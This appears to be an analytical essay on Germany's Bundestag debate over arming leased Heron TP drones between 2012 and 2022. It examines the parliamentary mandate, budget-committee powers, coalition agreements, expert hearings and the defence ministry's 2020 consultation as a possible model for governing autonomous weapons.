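# Germany's parliamentary debate over armed drones, 2012 to 2022, as a model for governing autonomous weapons

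## What the Bundestag was deciding, and by what powers

On 6 April 2022 the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, approved the purchase of 140 missiles for five Israeli-made drones that the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, was leasing. The vote cleared the way for Germany's first armed drones and ended a dispute that had lasted about ten years.

Until then German forces flew drones only for reconnaissance and left armed ones to their allies, according to AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022). The Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, had wanted armed drones for years, but the Social Democrats (SPD), their junior partner in government until 2021, would not agree. The SPD then formed a coalition with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). The three parties agreed to allow armed drones and went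 ahead with them six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Human crews decide what these drones fire at, so using the German process as a model for governing autonomous weapons means applying it to a different kind of machine. How well the model applies depends a good deal on what parliament was deciding and what powers it had.

### The drones, and what a missile adds

The Bundeswehr flew the Israeli Heron 1, which carries cameras and no weapons, in Afghanistan from 2010 and in Mali from 2016. Germany leases its successor, the larger Heron TP, through Airbus. Israel Aerospace Industries makes both aircraft and built the Heron TP to carry missiles. But the lease of June 2018 restricted Germany to unarmed reconnaissance, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*, which dates the ministry's choice of the aircraft to 2016. *Heron TP* (2020), by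 Anja Dahlmann of the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, dates the government's choice to 2014. It attributes part of the delay to a lawsuit over the award by the American competitor General Atomics, which lasted for years.

The Heron TP is a stopgap until the Eurodrone, which France, Germany, Italy and Spain are jointly developing, is ready. The Bundestag approved the Eurodrone project in April 2021, again without weapons, according to The Defense Post's *German Defense Minister Continues to Campaign for Armed Drones*. In 2020 the partners planned first deliveries for 2025, but by December 2022 the German government expected its 21 aircraft to be operational in 2032.

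The fullest official account of what arming drones would change is the *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020), which the defence ministry (BMVg) sent to parliament on 3 July that year. Its main example comes from the German camp at Kunduz in Afghanistan. On 31 August 2019 a Heron 1 drone overhead showed Taliban fighters setting up a rocket position. They fired eight 107-millimetre rockets, four of which landed inside the camp. Nobody was hurt, which the ministry credits to the drone's warning. It argued that an armed drone could have hit the launchers at once. It also argued that a drone already accompanying a convoy can intervene in an ambush, while a combat jet usually has to take off first or fly in from a holding area.

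The ministry wanted these weapons, and the Kunduz example generously assumes that the crew had identified the launcher and that an officer would have released a missile in the short time before the rockets flew. Dahlmann still accepted the protection of troops as a strong argument, but she objected that five aircraft cannot cover every convoy and camp, and that a well-equipped enemy can easily shoot down a slow drone. She judged arming these particular aircraft fairly unproblematic and of limited military use, and worried instead about the next generation of drones.

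### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Remote piloting means people fly the aircraft and decide on firing from somewhere else. Under the procedure the BMVg described for an armed Heron TP, the crew would work in a ground station in the area of operations and report any hostile act they saw on their screens to a command post. An officer there watches the same video, can call on a legal adviser, and checks the rules of engagement, the usually classified rules on when and how soldiers may use force in that mission. If the officer releases the weapon, the crew receives an order with a defined target, and as a rule the commander of the troops on the ground calls in the shot. The crew can verify the aim point through the missile's own optical sensor and can break off the attack.

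An automated machine follows a fixed rule. For example, many military aircraft carry a device that releases flares when a sensor detects an approaching missile. The same input always produces the same response, so an engineer can predict what the device will do.

A machine performs a task autonomously when it handles circumstances that nobody specified in advance, often using software trained on examples. A one-way attack drone, for instance, searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. The search is autonomous if the drone's software singles out a tank by comparing camera images with patterns drawn from thousands of training pictures.

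All three words describe functions better than they describe whole weapons. A remotely piloted drone can hold its altitude on autopilot while a human controls the trigger, and an attack drone can find a tank by itself and still wait for a soldier's go-ahead. The German government reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons wholly outside human control. By any of these definitions the Heron TP is remotely piloted, and the BMVg was right to call it that. Dahlmann expected autonomy to arrive piecemeal, with many grey areas on the way. Engineers have an incentive at every step, because each function they move from the ground station to the aircraft makes it faster and less dependent on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

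### One weapon, several decisions

German practice treats leasing a drone that can carry missiles, buying the missiles, and sending the armed drone on a mission as separate steps, and parliament had a role in each. The defence ministry (BMVg) set out the order in 2020. Technicians would first prepare and certify the aircraft to carry the weapon. If parliament approved, the ministry would buy missiles and train crews. A mission would then need its own extra training and parliamentary approval. The ministry also had to carry out a legal review of the weapon under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It allowed at least a year from purchase to first readiness and at least two years to full readiness. In December 2022 the government forecast a first armed capability for mid-2024.

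So the vote of April 2022 settled whether the Bundeswehr could own the missiles. It sent no armed drone anywhere.

### The mandate

When foreigners call the Bundeswehr a parliamentary army, they usually mean that the Bundestag must approve its deployments. The requirement dates from a case that began in 1993, when the government committed troops to missions in Bosnia-Herzegovina and Somalia, and the FDP and SPD complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 12 July 1994 the court ruled that the constitution, the Basic Law, allows such missions, but that the government must obtain the Bundestag's approval, in principle beforehand, for any deployment of armed forces (headnotes in English in German History in Documents and Images, *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr*). According to a summary of the ruling by the lawyers' association IALANA (2015), parliament approved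 mutual defence in general when it ratified the NATO treaty, but must still decide on the specific deployment if someone attacks an ally. The Bundeswehr's *Army on operations* calls this requirement the "parliamentary reservation", its standard English name.

The judges left the details to legislation, and the Bundestag supplied them in the Parliamentary Participation Act. The official text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), has nine short sections. Only the federal government can start the procedure. It must send its request in good time before the mission begins and state:

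- the task and the area of operations
- the legal basis
- the maximum number of soldiers
- the capabilities of the forces
- the planned duration, the expected cost and the financing

The Bundestag then approves the request or rejects it. Amendments are not allowed.

Because the Bundestag cannot amend the government's request, a member who supports a mission but dislikes armed drones can only press the government to change the request before submitting it, or vote against the whole mission. Armed drones would be listed in the request under "capabilities", but the Act does not fix how detailed that entry must be. The budget committee's 2022 resolution seems to address this gap. The draft that Nienaber (2022) of Bloomberg obtained required parliament's explicit approval for combat use of the drones.

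The Bundestag can approve small, low-intensity missions without a debate. The request circulates in writing and counts as approved after seven days unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members ask for a debate. The same procedure can be used to renew a mandate whose content stays the same, so a renewal that newly added armed drones would presumably not qualify. In an emergency the government may act first, but a Constitutional Court ruling of 23 September 2015, reproduced by Omnilex (2015), requires it to go to parliament promptly and to bring the troops home if the Bundestag demands it. If the operation is already over by then, the Bundestag does not vote on it. Under the Act, the Bundestag can also revoke a mandate at any time.

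The Act has two limits that matter for later weapons. It exempts preparation and planning, so a mandate cannot stop a purchase, a training course or a research contract. It also covers only deployments abroad and does not change the constitution's separate rules for an attack on Germany. In a 2008 judgment excerpted in the journal Blätter, the Constitutional Court said that the Basic Law entrusts decisions on war and peace to the Bundestag when Germany is attacked too. But a parliament declaring a state of defence decides whether the country is at war, without a list of capabilities in front of it.

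### The 25-million-euro rule

The budget committee decides on purchases. On 25 May 1981, after the cost of the Tornado combat aircraft had exceeded the budget, the committee resolved that it wanted to see large defence contracts before the ministry signed them. The threshold was 50 million marks, later 25 million euros. *Verträge mit einem Finanzvolumen von über 25 Millionen Euro* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), a paper by parliament's research service, recounts this history. The rule became statute on 1 July 2022, and a contract above the threshold now has no effect until the committee approves it. When the committee voted on the missiles three months earlier, its veto rested on four decades of practice rather than statute.

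The missiles cost far more than the threshold. Army Recognition's *Germany to invest EUR 152 mn to arm its MALE Heron TP* puts the cost at 152.6 million euros for 80 operational missiles and 60 for training. Jennings (2022), writing in Janes, quoted a round Bundeswehr figure of 150 million euros for weapons, training and maintenance.

A majority of the committee can stop a contract at the last point before it takes effect, and the full chamber does not have to vote. The public sees little of this process. The defence committee also approved the missiles on 6 April 2022, in a closed meeting, and Nienaber's sources would not give their names because the information was confidential. Secrecy is routine and has little to do with how sensitive the item is. For example, a 2025 Bundestag agenda, *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, lists a contract for 115 mobile field kitchens, marked for official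 use only.

The same agenda shows that the finance ministry submits these proposals, so the government can also block a contract by not submitting it. In December 2020 the finance ministry, then under the SPD's Olaf Scholz, did not pass the missile proposal on to the committee, so the committee could not vote on it.

Whether an order needs the committee's approval depends on its price, so a small first order of a new kind of weapon may not need it, while a large order of field kitchens does. In August 2025 the head of the Bundeswehr's procurement office reopened the argument about the threshold, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). Large drone orders still need approval, and dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) covers one that the committee passed in February 2026.

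### Spending conditions

Because the committee can refuse money, it can also ask for something in return for approving it. It does this through a *Maßgabebeschluss*, a resolution stating what it expects of the government when the government spends the money. In a typical one, the committee demands a report by a certain date. The two most important in the drone debate went further, with the 2018 resolution keeping the lease separate from the decision to arm the drones and the 2022 resolution setting terms for using the missiles. Any majority on the committee, in practice the governing parties, can pass such a resolution during the annual budget or alongside a single contract.

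The budget committee's conditions do not in principle bind the government, according to *Maßgabebeschlüsse des Haushaltsausschusses* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2023). A committee's ordinary role is to prepare decisions for the full chamber. It can bind the government only where the chamber has authorised it precisely enough, and no law gives the budget committee a general power to do so. The conditions become binding when the budget plan, which the chamber adopts by law, repeats their content in a note to a budget line. Such a note can also block the money until the government has delivered what the committee asked for.

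Politically, they have carried more weight. The BMVg wrote in 2020 that the Bundestag had to lift the 2018 resolution before the Heron TP could be armed, and it treated this as a fixed step in its plan. Conditions can also advance a project. The government said in December 2022 that it would arm the Eurodrone on the basis of a committee resolution of 19 May that year.

Thorsten Frei, who managed the parliamentary business of the CDU/CSU group, by then in opposition, objected to the 2022 resolution. In *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig* (Frei 2022), he complained that parliament was taking over the operational control of combat drones and explaining tactics to the troops. In the research service's reading, a committee resolution could not do that by its own legal force. But the ministry has good reason to comply because it will need the same committee's vote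 for its next contract, and most of the resolution's influence probably comes from that need.

Spending conditions are the most adaptable of these instruments for a weapon with autonomous functions, because they can set rules for the weapon itself, such as who must approve a target. A mandate applies to a mission, and under the 25-million-euro rule parliament approves or rejects a contract.

### Hearings, questions and motions

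A committee can invite experts to a public hearing on anything it is considering, and a quarter of its members can force one on a bill or motion that the chamber has sent to it as lead committee. The defence committee held hearings on armed drones in 2014 and 2020. Hearings have no formal effect on the decision that follows, but they can put objections on the record and, if enough members want it, use up time.

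Any parliamentary group, however small, or five per cent of members can submit written questions at any time, and the government replies in writing. The right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD) submitted questions in late 2022, and the Bundesregierung's reply, *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, dated 1 December, is the source of the Eurodrone and mid-2024 dates above. The government declined to endorse anything in the AfD's introduction to the questions, and it answered the question about the price of each Eurodrone only by referring to an earlier answer. The research service's 2024 paper lists the legal grounds on which ministers may withhold information as the executive's own core sphere, the welfare of the state and the rights of third parties.

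An opposition group can also table a motion and make the other groups vote on it. In the closing debate on the 2021 budget, the FDP moved that the Bundestag arm the Heron TP quickly, take all the remaining steps immediately, and require a progress report to the budget committee by 31 January 2021 (FDP 2020). Such motions seldom pass, but they were awkward for the CDU and CSU, who wanted the missiles as much as the FDP did and had a coalition partner to consider.

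### Coalition agreements

That awkwardness came from the coalition agreement, a written programme that German parties negotiate before they form a government. Party leaders write it, usually in the weeks after an election, and it determines which proposals reach parliament. No court will enforce it, but the parties keep to it because breaking it can end the coalition.

In 2018 the CDU, CSU and SPD agreed that the Bundestag would decide on weapons for the Heron TP only after a detailed assessment under international law, constitutional law and ethics. Nobody defined when the assessment would be complete, and in 2020 one side claimed it was finished while the other claimed it had barely begun. The next coalition approved arming the drones in its 2021 agreement (Overt Defense, *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement*, 2022). That was before the invasion of Ukraine, so the war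 cannot fully explain the vote in April 2022.

This instrument did more than any other to delay the missiles. The mandate never applied because Germany had no armed drones to send.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2022

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Defence minister Thomas de Maizière (CDU) calls weapons ethically neutral as the argument over armed drones begins |
| 2014 | The defence committee holds a public hearing on the legal and ethical aspects of armed drones |
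| 2016 | The defence ministry opts to lease the Heron TP; General Atomics challenges the award |
| March 2018 | The CDU, CSU and SPD agree that parliament will decide on arming only after a legal and ethical assessment |
| June 2018 | Germany signs the lease for five Heron TP, without weapons |
| 3 July 2020 | The defence ministry reports to parliament, recommends arming and annexes 15 principles for use |
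| October 2020 | The defence committee hears experts on arming |
| December 2020 | The SPD withholds its consent; the missile proposal does not reach the budget committee |
| April 2021 | The Bundestag approves the Eurodrone, without weapons |
| November 2021 | The SPD, Greens and FDP agree to allow the arming of drones |
| February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine; Chancellor Scholz announces a 100-billion-euro fund for the Bundeswehr |
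| 6 April 2022 | The defence and budget committees approve 140 missiles for the Heron TP, with conditions |
| 19 May 2022 | The budget committee passes the resolution on which the government bases its plan to arm the Eurodrone |

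## How the decision was put off and split in two, 2012 to 2018

The Bundeswehr's lease on the Heron 1 drone was due to end in October 2014, so by 2012 the defence ministry needed a successor. Crews in Afghanistan could watch an attack develop through the drone's cameras but could do nothing about it from the air. According to the institute SWP (2012), this was one reason for wanting an armed drone.

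In July 2012, according to the SPD-Fraktion's *Haltung der Bundesregierung zum Erwerb und Einsatz von Kampfdrohnen* (2012), the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, still held that armed drones were not yet up for decision and that it was too early for a public discussion. Within weeks he told the newspaper Die Welt that he wanted them, as DW's *Drones in German arsenal?* (2012) reported. He said a drone was "quite simply a plane without a pilot" and that planes are allowed to carry weapons. He also compared drones to torpedoes and rockets that track their targets without direct human involvement. This was an odd way to defend a remotely piloted aircraft, because those weapons leave more of the work to the machine.

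People remembered a different remark, that ethically a weapon is always to be regarded as neutral and that what matters is who uses it, when and how (quoted in German on Sicherheitspolitik-Blog). This amounted to an argument against any special debate about the purchase. If only the use of a weapon can be right or wrong, parliament can judge that when it votes on a mission, and a drone with missiles raises no more questions than a jet. In April 2013 he put the point more carefully. The ethicist Koch (2014), in *Leben unter Drohnen*, reports him saying that the core ethical question was whether military force was legitimate at all, whatever the weapon. An analysis in a reader from the Green-affiliated Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2013) concluded that his remark about neutrality had only stoked the argument.

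### Thirty-nine questions and a debate

On 17 October 2012 the SPD, then in opposition, submitted 39 written questions. One asked whether anti-personnel mines, cluster bombs and chemical agents were ethically neutral too. The reply took more than seven months. The SPD complained that the economy minister, who had no responsibility for the subject, had delayed it by a month.

The Bundesregierung (2013) answered on 29 May, through the defence ministry, without repeating de Maizière's phrase. It saw a need for debate in politics and society. It added that mines, cluster bombs and chemical weapons were banned because of specific properties, partly for ethical reasons, and that drones did not share those properties. By accepting that some weapons have properties that justify a ban, the government conceded that a weapon can raise an ethical question before anyone fires it. The remaining disagreement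 was over whether drones are such a weapon.

The government said it had taken no final decision to buy armed drones and that such a decision needed a broad debate in society. When the SPD asked whether the drones would be able to engage targets autonomously, the government referred back to this answer. But it already had a ceiling of 16 drones in this class, with up to five of them from 2016 and weapons as an option. A few months earlier, in an answer quoted in Schwarz's *Drohnen* (2013), it had told the socialist Left Party (Die Linke) that armed reconnaissance was indispensable for protecting troops when a situation suddenly worsened. *Die Drückeberger vom Dienst*, a post on the blog Bretterblog, objected that a ministry which says it cannot do without something is hardly inviting discussion.

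The Bundestag debated the matter in full session on 25 April 2013. According to the agenda in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 17/237* (2013), each of the three opposition parties had a motion before the chamber:

- The Left wanted Germany to renounce armed drones and to ban research, production and trade in them.
- The Greens, in Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Keine bewaffneten Drohnen für die Bundeswehr* (2013), also opposed them and demanded a broad debate on the risks before any procurement.
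- The SPD, in the SPD-Fraktion's *Für eine umfassende Debatte zum Thema Kampfdrohnen* (2013), asked the government to decide nothing until it had fully answered all the questions of security policy, international law and ethics.

The SPD's position was unclear. In the defence committee it had voted with the governing CDU/CSU and FDP against the Left's motion, while the Greens abstained, according to the committee's report to the Deutscher Bundestag. Then on 10 June the executive of the SPD (2013) rejected the purchase outright. A demand for a review first was compatible with both votes. It also suited people who wanted armed drones and expected them to pass a review, which is probably why it survived the election when the other proposals did not.

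De Maizière had his own reasons to wait. According to *Kampfdrohnen für die Bundeswehr?*, he thought an aircraft could be chosen by the end of 2013 and meant to put the choice to the newly elected Bundestag. He was also in trouble over the Euro Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. By the Greens' later figure, the ministry had spent half a billion euros on it without getting a working aircraft.

### The 2013 clause

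After the September election the CDU and CSU had to govern with the SPD. In their coalition agreement the three parties promised to "carefully examine" all the related questions of international and constitutional law, security policy and ethics before deciding to procure "qualitatively new weapon systems". This commitment was close to the SPD's April motion but added constitutional law. The government repeated the agreement's wording in July 2014, in its *Entwicklung einer sogenannten europäischen Drohne und das Angebot einer bewaffnungsfähigen Langstreckendrohne MALE2020* (2014).

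The parties set no deadline for the examination, did not say who would conduct it or how to tell when it was finished, and did not provide for a vote at the end. They also left it unclear what counted as a new weapon system. The Left Party later read the clause as covering any drone that could carry weapons. On a narrower reading, a drone delivered without missiles is a reconnaissance aircraft and needs no examination.

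### A drone that could be armed later

Ursula von der Leyen (CDU), who succeeded de Maizière as defence minister, told the Bundestag on 2 July 2014 that the Bundeswehr should have drones capable of carrying weapons and would arm them if the need arose. She added that she saw no scenario at the time that required an armed drone. The Bundesregierung's *Planungen des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung zum Einsatz waffenfähiger bzw. bewaffneter Drohnen* (2014) confirmed this in September. With the combat mission in Afghanistan ending, no remaining mandate called for armed aircraft, and the ministry was not preparing a decision on an armed drone or its ammunition.

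To reassure doubters, von der Leyen told the Bundestag that its members laid down what a mandate looks like. The Greens asked whether that was consistent with the Parliamentary Participation Act, which lets the Bundestag approve or reject a mandate but not amend it. The ministry replied that she had been describing the constitutional principle. The safeguard she was offering in return for a drone that could be armed was real, but it gave members less control than she had implied.

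By then the postponement was prolonging itself, because the coalition wanted questions about armed drones examined before it chose a weapon, and the ministry could not answer them until a weapon had been chosen. The Greens asked who would give the order to fire, how long crews would have to train and how armed drones would affect the Bundeswehr's doctrine. The ministry left the firing order to the rules of engagement for each mission. It could not estimate the training time because it had not chosen an aircraft, and it could not foresee the effect on doctrine because its plans were not advanced enough. A year earlier it had declined to say who would bear legal and political responsibility for a strike, saying that Germany had no armed drones.

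On 12 January 2016 the inspector general, Germany's most senior soldier, selected the Heron TP. The Bundesregierung's *Geplante Bewaffnung der in Israel stationierten deutschen Kampfdrohnen* (2017) lists the conditions the ministry attached to his choice, including proof that the form of financing made economic sense and a forecast from the aviation authorities that certifying the aircraft and integrating weapons would carry low risk. According to a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the ministry could still turn to an American rival, General Atomics' Predator, if the Heron TP failed certification.

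General Atomics complained about the choice, and when the ministry rejected the complaint in April 2016, the company went to court. On 31 May 2017 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf ruled that the award to Airbus was lawful. Meanwhile, the ministry's procurement office had compared leasing with buying and found leasing cheaper over the planned period.

Four weeks after the ruling, the lease was ready for the Bundestag's last committee meetings before the 2017 election, but it did not come to a vote. Die Linke's *Keine Beschaffung von bewaffneten Drohnen* (2018) says the item was taken off the defence committee's agenda, and the government confirmed that neither the defence committee nor the budget committee had finished considering it. By then the SPD was campaigning against leasing a drone that could carry weapons.

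The SPD (2021) later blamed years of obstruction in the defence ministry for the lack of a proper debate, but others shared responsibility for the delay up to 2018. Almost three and a half years passed between de Maizière's interview and the selection of an aircraft, and for most of that time the ministry was still comparing models under a coalition clause that nobody had put into practice. The complaint and the lawsuit took a little over a year. The SPD's refusal added about another year, much of it taken up by an election and unusually long coalition talks, but the SPD got better terms as a result.

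### The 2018 clause and the lease

In March 2018 the same three parties agreed to lease the Heron TP. They also agreed that the Bundestag would decide "separately" on weapons for it, after a "detailed" assessment under international law, constitutional law and ethics.

In 2018 the parties were stricter than in 2013 about the decision itself. They named the Bundestag as the body that would decide, and they ruled out deciding on the missiles together with the aircraft. But they also moved the review later. In 2013 it was supposed to come before a new weapon system, while in 2018 it only had to come before the missiles, by which time Germany would already have the drone. The list of questions for review no longer included security policy, which covers whether Germany needs armed drones at all.

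The budget committee approved the lease on 13 June 2018, and Airbus and the Bundeswehr's procurement office signed it the next day. The Left Party set out the terms in written questions that summer:

- **Price:** 895 million euros, of which 718 million went to Airbus and 177 million to the Israeli government. The total included 50 million for the technical preparation for weapons.
- **Length:** nine years, two for setting up and seven for use, after which the aircraft go back to the manufacturer.
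- **Equipment:** five aircraft and four ground segments.
- **Deployment:** about 100 million euros extra for a first country, Mali, and 210 million more for a second, Afghanistan.
- **Base:** the Israeli air force's airfield at Tel Nof, near Tel Aviv.

The ministry chose the Tel Nof base in Israel because it made training flights simpler and because the manufacturer is nearby. During training, an Israeli officer would sit in the German ground station with authority over the flight path. The Left Party asked whether German members of parliament could inspect the base if the two governments fell out. The memorandum with Israel, which is not legally binding, did not address this, so members had no guaranteed right to visit. The Bundestag had reserved the decision about the weapons for itself, but it could not discuss their details in public because Israel had classified them. The German government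 regarded the classification as Israel's sovereign right.

The budget committee attached a spending condition, committee paper 19/0699, to its approval, which barred arming the drones until parliament had decided. The defence ministry complied. In August 2018 it reported in the Bundesregierung's *Betrieb von Drohnen der Luftwaffe auf dem israelischen Flughafen Tel Nof* (2018) that the Bundeswehr owned no ammunition that would fit the Heron TP, was holding no talks with Israel about weapons, and would train crews to use them only after the Bundestag had voted.

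### Had the lease settled the matter?

Tobias Lindner, a Green member of the budget committee, doubted that the second decision would be genuine. He called the promised debate "a farce given what's already included in this contract", according to DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones* (2018). He was referring to the 50 million euros. He named the wrong contract, since the one with Airbus included no work on weapons and the preparation came under the agreement with Israel, but the same committee had approved the whole package.

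The ministry's answers supported the critics' case better than the money did. Every version of the Heron TP is technically able to carry weapons, and all five German aircraft have standard mounting points under the wings and the fuselage. When The Left asked why the ministry was paying for the preparation before anyone had decided on arming, the ministry replied that retrofitting the fleet later would take at least two years, during which too few aircraft would be available. That reason makes sense if one expects the Bundestag to approve arming. The 2016 selection had already depended on a forecast that weapons would be easy to integrate.

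Germany could also have chosen differently, since in 2013 the ministry was considering three aircraft, including a modified Heron 1. The ordinary Heron 1 is too small to carry weapons, according to DW. It is unclear whether the modified version could have carried them, but a coalition that seriously wanted to keep the question open had reason to look at it closely.

The Left pointed out that the "debate in society" promised in 2013 had consisted of a single committee hearing lasting several hours, and it asked what form the new assessment would take. The government answered that the debate would take place when the ministry submitted the weapons purchase under the 25-million-euro rule. By then the ministry would have picked a missile and negotiated a price, so it would be a poor time to start asking whether Germany should have armed drones. The ministry eventually started a consultation before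 that point, in 2020.

Defenders of the split could point out that the leased drone was useful without missiles. Von der Leyen argued that the Heron TP flew longer and delivered sharper video than its predecessor, which helped to protect soldiers on the ground. The main German modifications were a weather radar, de-icing, collision warning and encrypted voice communication, none of them related to firing a weapon. NATO counted the aircraft only as a reconnaissance system in its planning. The Bundestag could therefore have permanently refused the missiles and kept a working drone, though 50 million euros of preparation would have gone unused.

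There were also substantial obstacles to arming the drones. Even in December 2020 the FDP, which wanted the missiles quickly, listed the agreement with Israel and the contract with Airbus as documents that the ministry would have to change first. Die Linke also treated the question as open. Its *Keine Ausrüstung der Bundeswehr mit bewaffneten Drohnen* (2020) cited the coalition's clause in September 2020 and asked the Bundestag to use the second decision to reject arming. Three months later the SPD withheld its consent.

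The defenders have the stronger case that there was a second decision, since nearly four years passed between the lease and the approval of the missiles, and arming was rejected once in that time. But the critics are right that the lease made approval more likely. The 50 million euros come to about a quarter of the total once the later price of the missiles is added, so the coalition had paid for a good part of the arming before the debate on it began. The lease probably also changed the question from whether Germany needed an armed drone, as in 2013, to why a drone that could carry missiles should fly without them.

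The barrier held because arming a Heron TP takes things that the Bundeswehr did not have: missiles, trained crews, a certificate and a new arrangement with Israel. Each required money or a signature, which gave parliament a chance to intervene. The barrier can be much weaker when only software is missing. The simulator that Germany ordered for itself had no function for firing weapons, but the one in Israel, on which German crews were also to train, did. The Left asked what would prevent the crews from using that function. The ministry answered that there was no technical lock and that it relied on organisational measures. Software that lets a weapon pick its own targets would be more like that function than like a missile. The manufacturer can build it in from the start or add it in an update, so there may be no later purchase for a committee to refuse.

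Splitting the decision also used up most of the nine-year lease, which began in June 2018 and runs out in 2027. The first armed drones were not due until mid-2024, which left about three years to use them.

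## The public hearings and the ministry's consultation

The coalition agreements did not specify who would carry out the promised review of law and ethics. In practice, the Bundestag's defence committee and the defence ministry divided the work. The committee questioned experts in June 2014 and again in October 2020. The ministry ran its own consultation from May 2020, in the first months of the pandemic. Peace groups that found it one-sided organised a hearing that September, and in each case the choice of speakers depended on the organiser.

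### The defence committee's hearing of 30 June 2014

The committee met on a Monday from 1 to 5 p.m. in a parliamentary office building in Berlin. According to the official notice, the Bundestag's *Völker-, verfassungsrechtliche sowie sicherheitspolitische und ethische Fragen im Zusammenhang mit unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen* (2014), the subject was unmanned aircraft with combat capabilities and the questions they raise in international law, constitutional law, security policy and ethics. Members of the public could watch but had no right to speak or ask questions. They had to register four days ahead with their name and date of birth, and registering did not guarantee a seat.

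The committee invited the soldiers' association, the Deutscher BundeswehrVerband, and eight individual experts. By profession the eight were:

- three lawyers: Thilo Marauhn and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, both professors of public and international law, and Elmar Giemulla, an honorary professor of aviation law
- two researchers: Marcel Dickow of the institute SWP and Niklas Schörnig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt
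- two office-holders: Lieutenant General Hans-Werner Fritz, who commanded the Bundeswehr's operations, and Hellmut Königshaus, the parliamentary commissioner to whom soldiers can complain
- one campaigner: Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist association in Tübingen

Nobody on the list was an ethicist by profession, although ethics was one of the four announced subjects. The committee could have found one, since the ethicist Koch published on drones that same year. Lawyers and peace researchers discuss morality, and the general and the soldiers' association could speak about what a state owes its troops. But a lawyer mainly asks whether the rules permit a strike, while an ethicist can ask whether a permitted strike is right. The coalition agreement listed ethics separately from law, so the coalition presumably saw a difference too.

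Parliamentary groups propose the experts for such hearings. If a committee limits the number of experts, the minority can name only a share proportional to its strength. In 2014 the governing CDU/CSU and SPD held about four fifths of the seats, which would have left the Left and the Greens with roughly two of the nine places. Marischka was the only panellist from an organisation that campaigns against German military missions. Three of the nine represented, commanded or looked after soldiers.

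The hearing had nine participants and lasted four hours, which left less than half an hour for each, including members' questions. Experts could make a fuller case in writing. Dickow (2014), a written statement with the same title as the hearing, began with reconnaissance. He thought unmanned aircraft had become a preferred tool for this, as long as the weather and control of the airspace allowed it.

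Two days after the hearing, on 2 July, von der Leyen told the Bundestag that she wanted drones that could be armed later. The committee had no time to draw conclusions from the hearing, and she had probably made her decision before it took place. The committee did not question a panel on arming drones again until 2020, so this was the single hearing that the Left Party later cited in criticizing the government.

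### The ministry's consultation, May to July 2020

In its closing report of July 2020, the defence ministry (BMVg) wrote that Germany had been debating armed drones intensively since 2014. SWP (2020) described the debate as dormant for years until the ministry revived it. SWP's account fits the timeline better, because more than two years passed between the coalition agreement of March 2018 and the ministry's first event. The SPD later complained that the ministry had waited until the first wave of the pandemic to begin.

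Defence minister Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer (CDU) came out in favour of buying armed drones in December 2019, according to *Kampfdrohnen!?* (Frey 2021), an article that calls on churches and peace groups to protest against them. That was five months before she opened the discussion.

The series ran under the hashtag #Drohnendebatte2020 and began on 11 May with a panel at the ministry in Berlin. Attendees included defence and arms experts, international lawyers and church representatives, according to *Bald auch bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr?* (2020), a press release from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. Distancing rules limited the ministry's largest conference room to 35 people, including the panel, so the ministry linked two more rooms by camera and let people there take part. It also fed in comments from social media.

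An online chat followed on 19 May. On 26 May officers discussed the military side with members of the Bundestag at the Bavarian state government's office in Berlin. The ministry's parliamentary state secretary, Peter Tauber, and the inspector general also held a live chat. *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), a slide presentation by Forum DL21, a left-wing group within the SPD, dates the end of the debate to 3 June, a little over three weeks after it began.

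The parties and the defence ministry disagreed even about how much consultation had taken place. The Left Party counted four live chats, while the SPD later mentioned a single discussion event in May. The ministry described a coordinated series for different audiences, including members of parliament, academics, civil society and the interested public.

The whole series cost about 150,000 euros, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einrichtung eines „Waffensystemunterstützungsteams“ für deutsche Kampfdrohnen*, a July 2020 reply to the Left Party. The missiles later cost roughly a thousand times as much. In October, the Bundesregierung's *Kosten und Nutzen der „Drohnendebatte“* gave a breakdown. One company supplied the live streams, with cameras, lighting, a backup satellite link and sign-language interpreters, and another supplied the chat software and its security. The opening event took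 the largest share. The money therefore went on letting people watch and write in from home, a reasonable priority in May 2020.

The ministry had no obvious way to let a large audience speak, but it did more to include the public than the 2014 hearing had. People could send questions by email, Twitter or chat, and the ministry published written answers to those it had not reached during the events. One person asked what use the drones would be if crews could not train in German airspace, and the ministry replied that it aimed to integrate them into that airspace in the long term. Another pointed out that NATO might leave Afghanistan before the Heron TP got there. NATO left in the summer of 2021, and Germany's Heron TPs never flew there.

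On 3 July, less than eight weeks after the opening panel, the ministry sent the parliamentary groups and committees its closing report, which recommended arming the drones. The ministry's claim to have taken part in a "broad" debate in society is based partly on contributions that citizens had made elsewhere after its initiative.

The report presents objections in a way that favours the ministry. In the chapter on ethics, unnamed "critics" worry that crews far from danger will fire more readily, and drone pilots answer that they are well aware of what they are doing. The critics fear a step towards autonomous weapons, and the ministry replies that people will always decide. They raise the "supposedly" high number of civilian deaths from drone strikes, and coalition politicians and the inspector general answer that other countries' practice is not a standard for Germany. The report follows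 every objection with a reply and never includes the critics' response. In the same chapter, soldiers with experience of missions complain that the ethical debate gives too little room to their dignity and rights, and the report includes no reply to them.

A reader would have to go back to the recordings to judge how well the critics argued. A summary by someone with no stake in the purchase would have been more useful to the members who had to decide.

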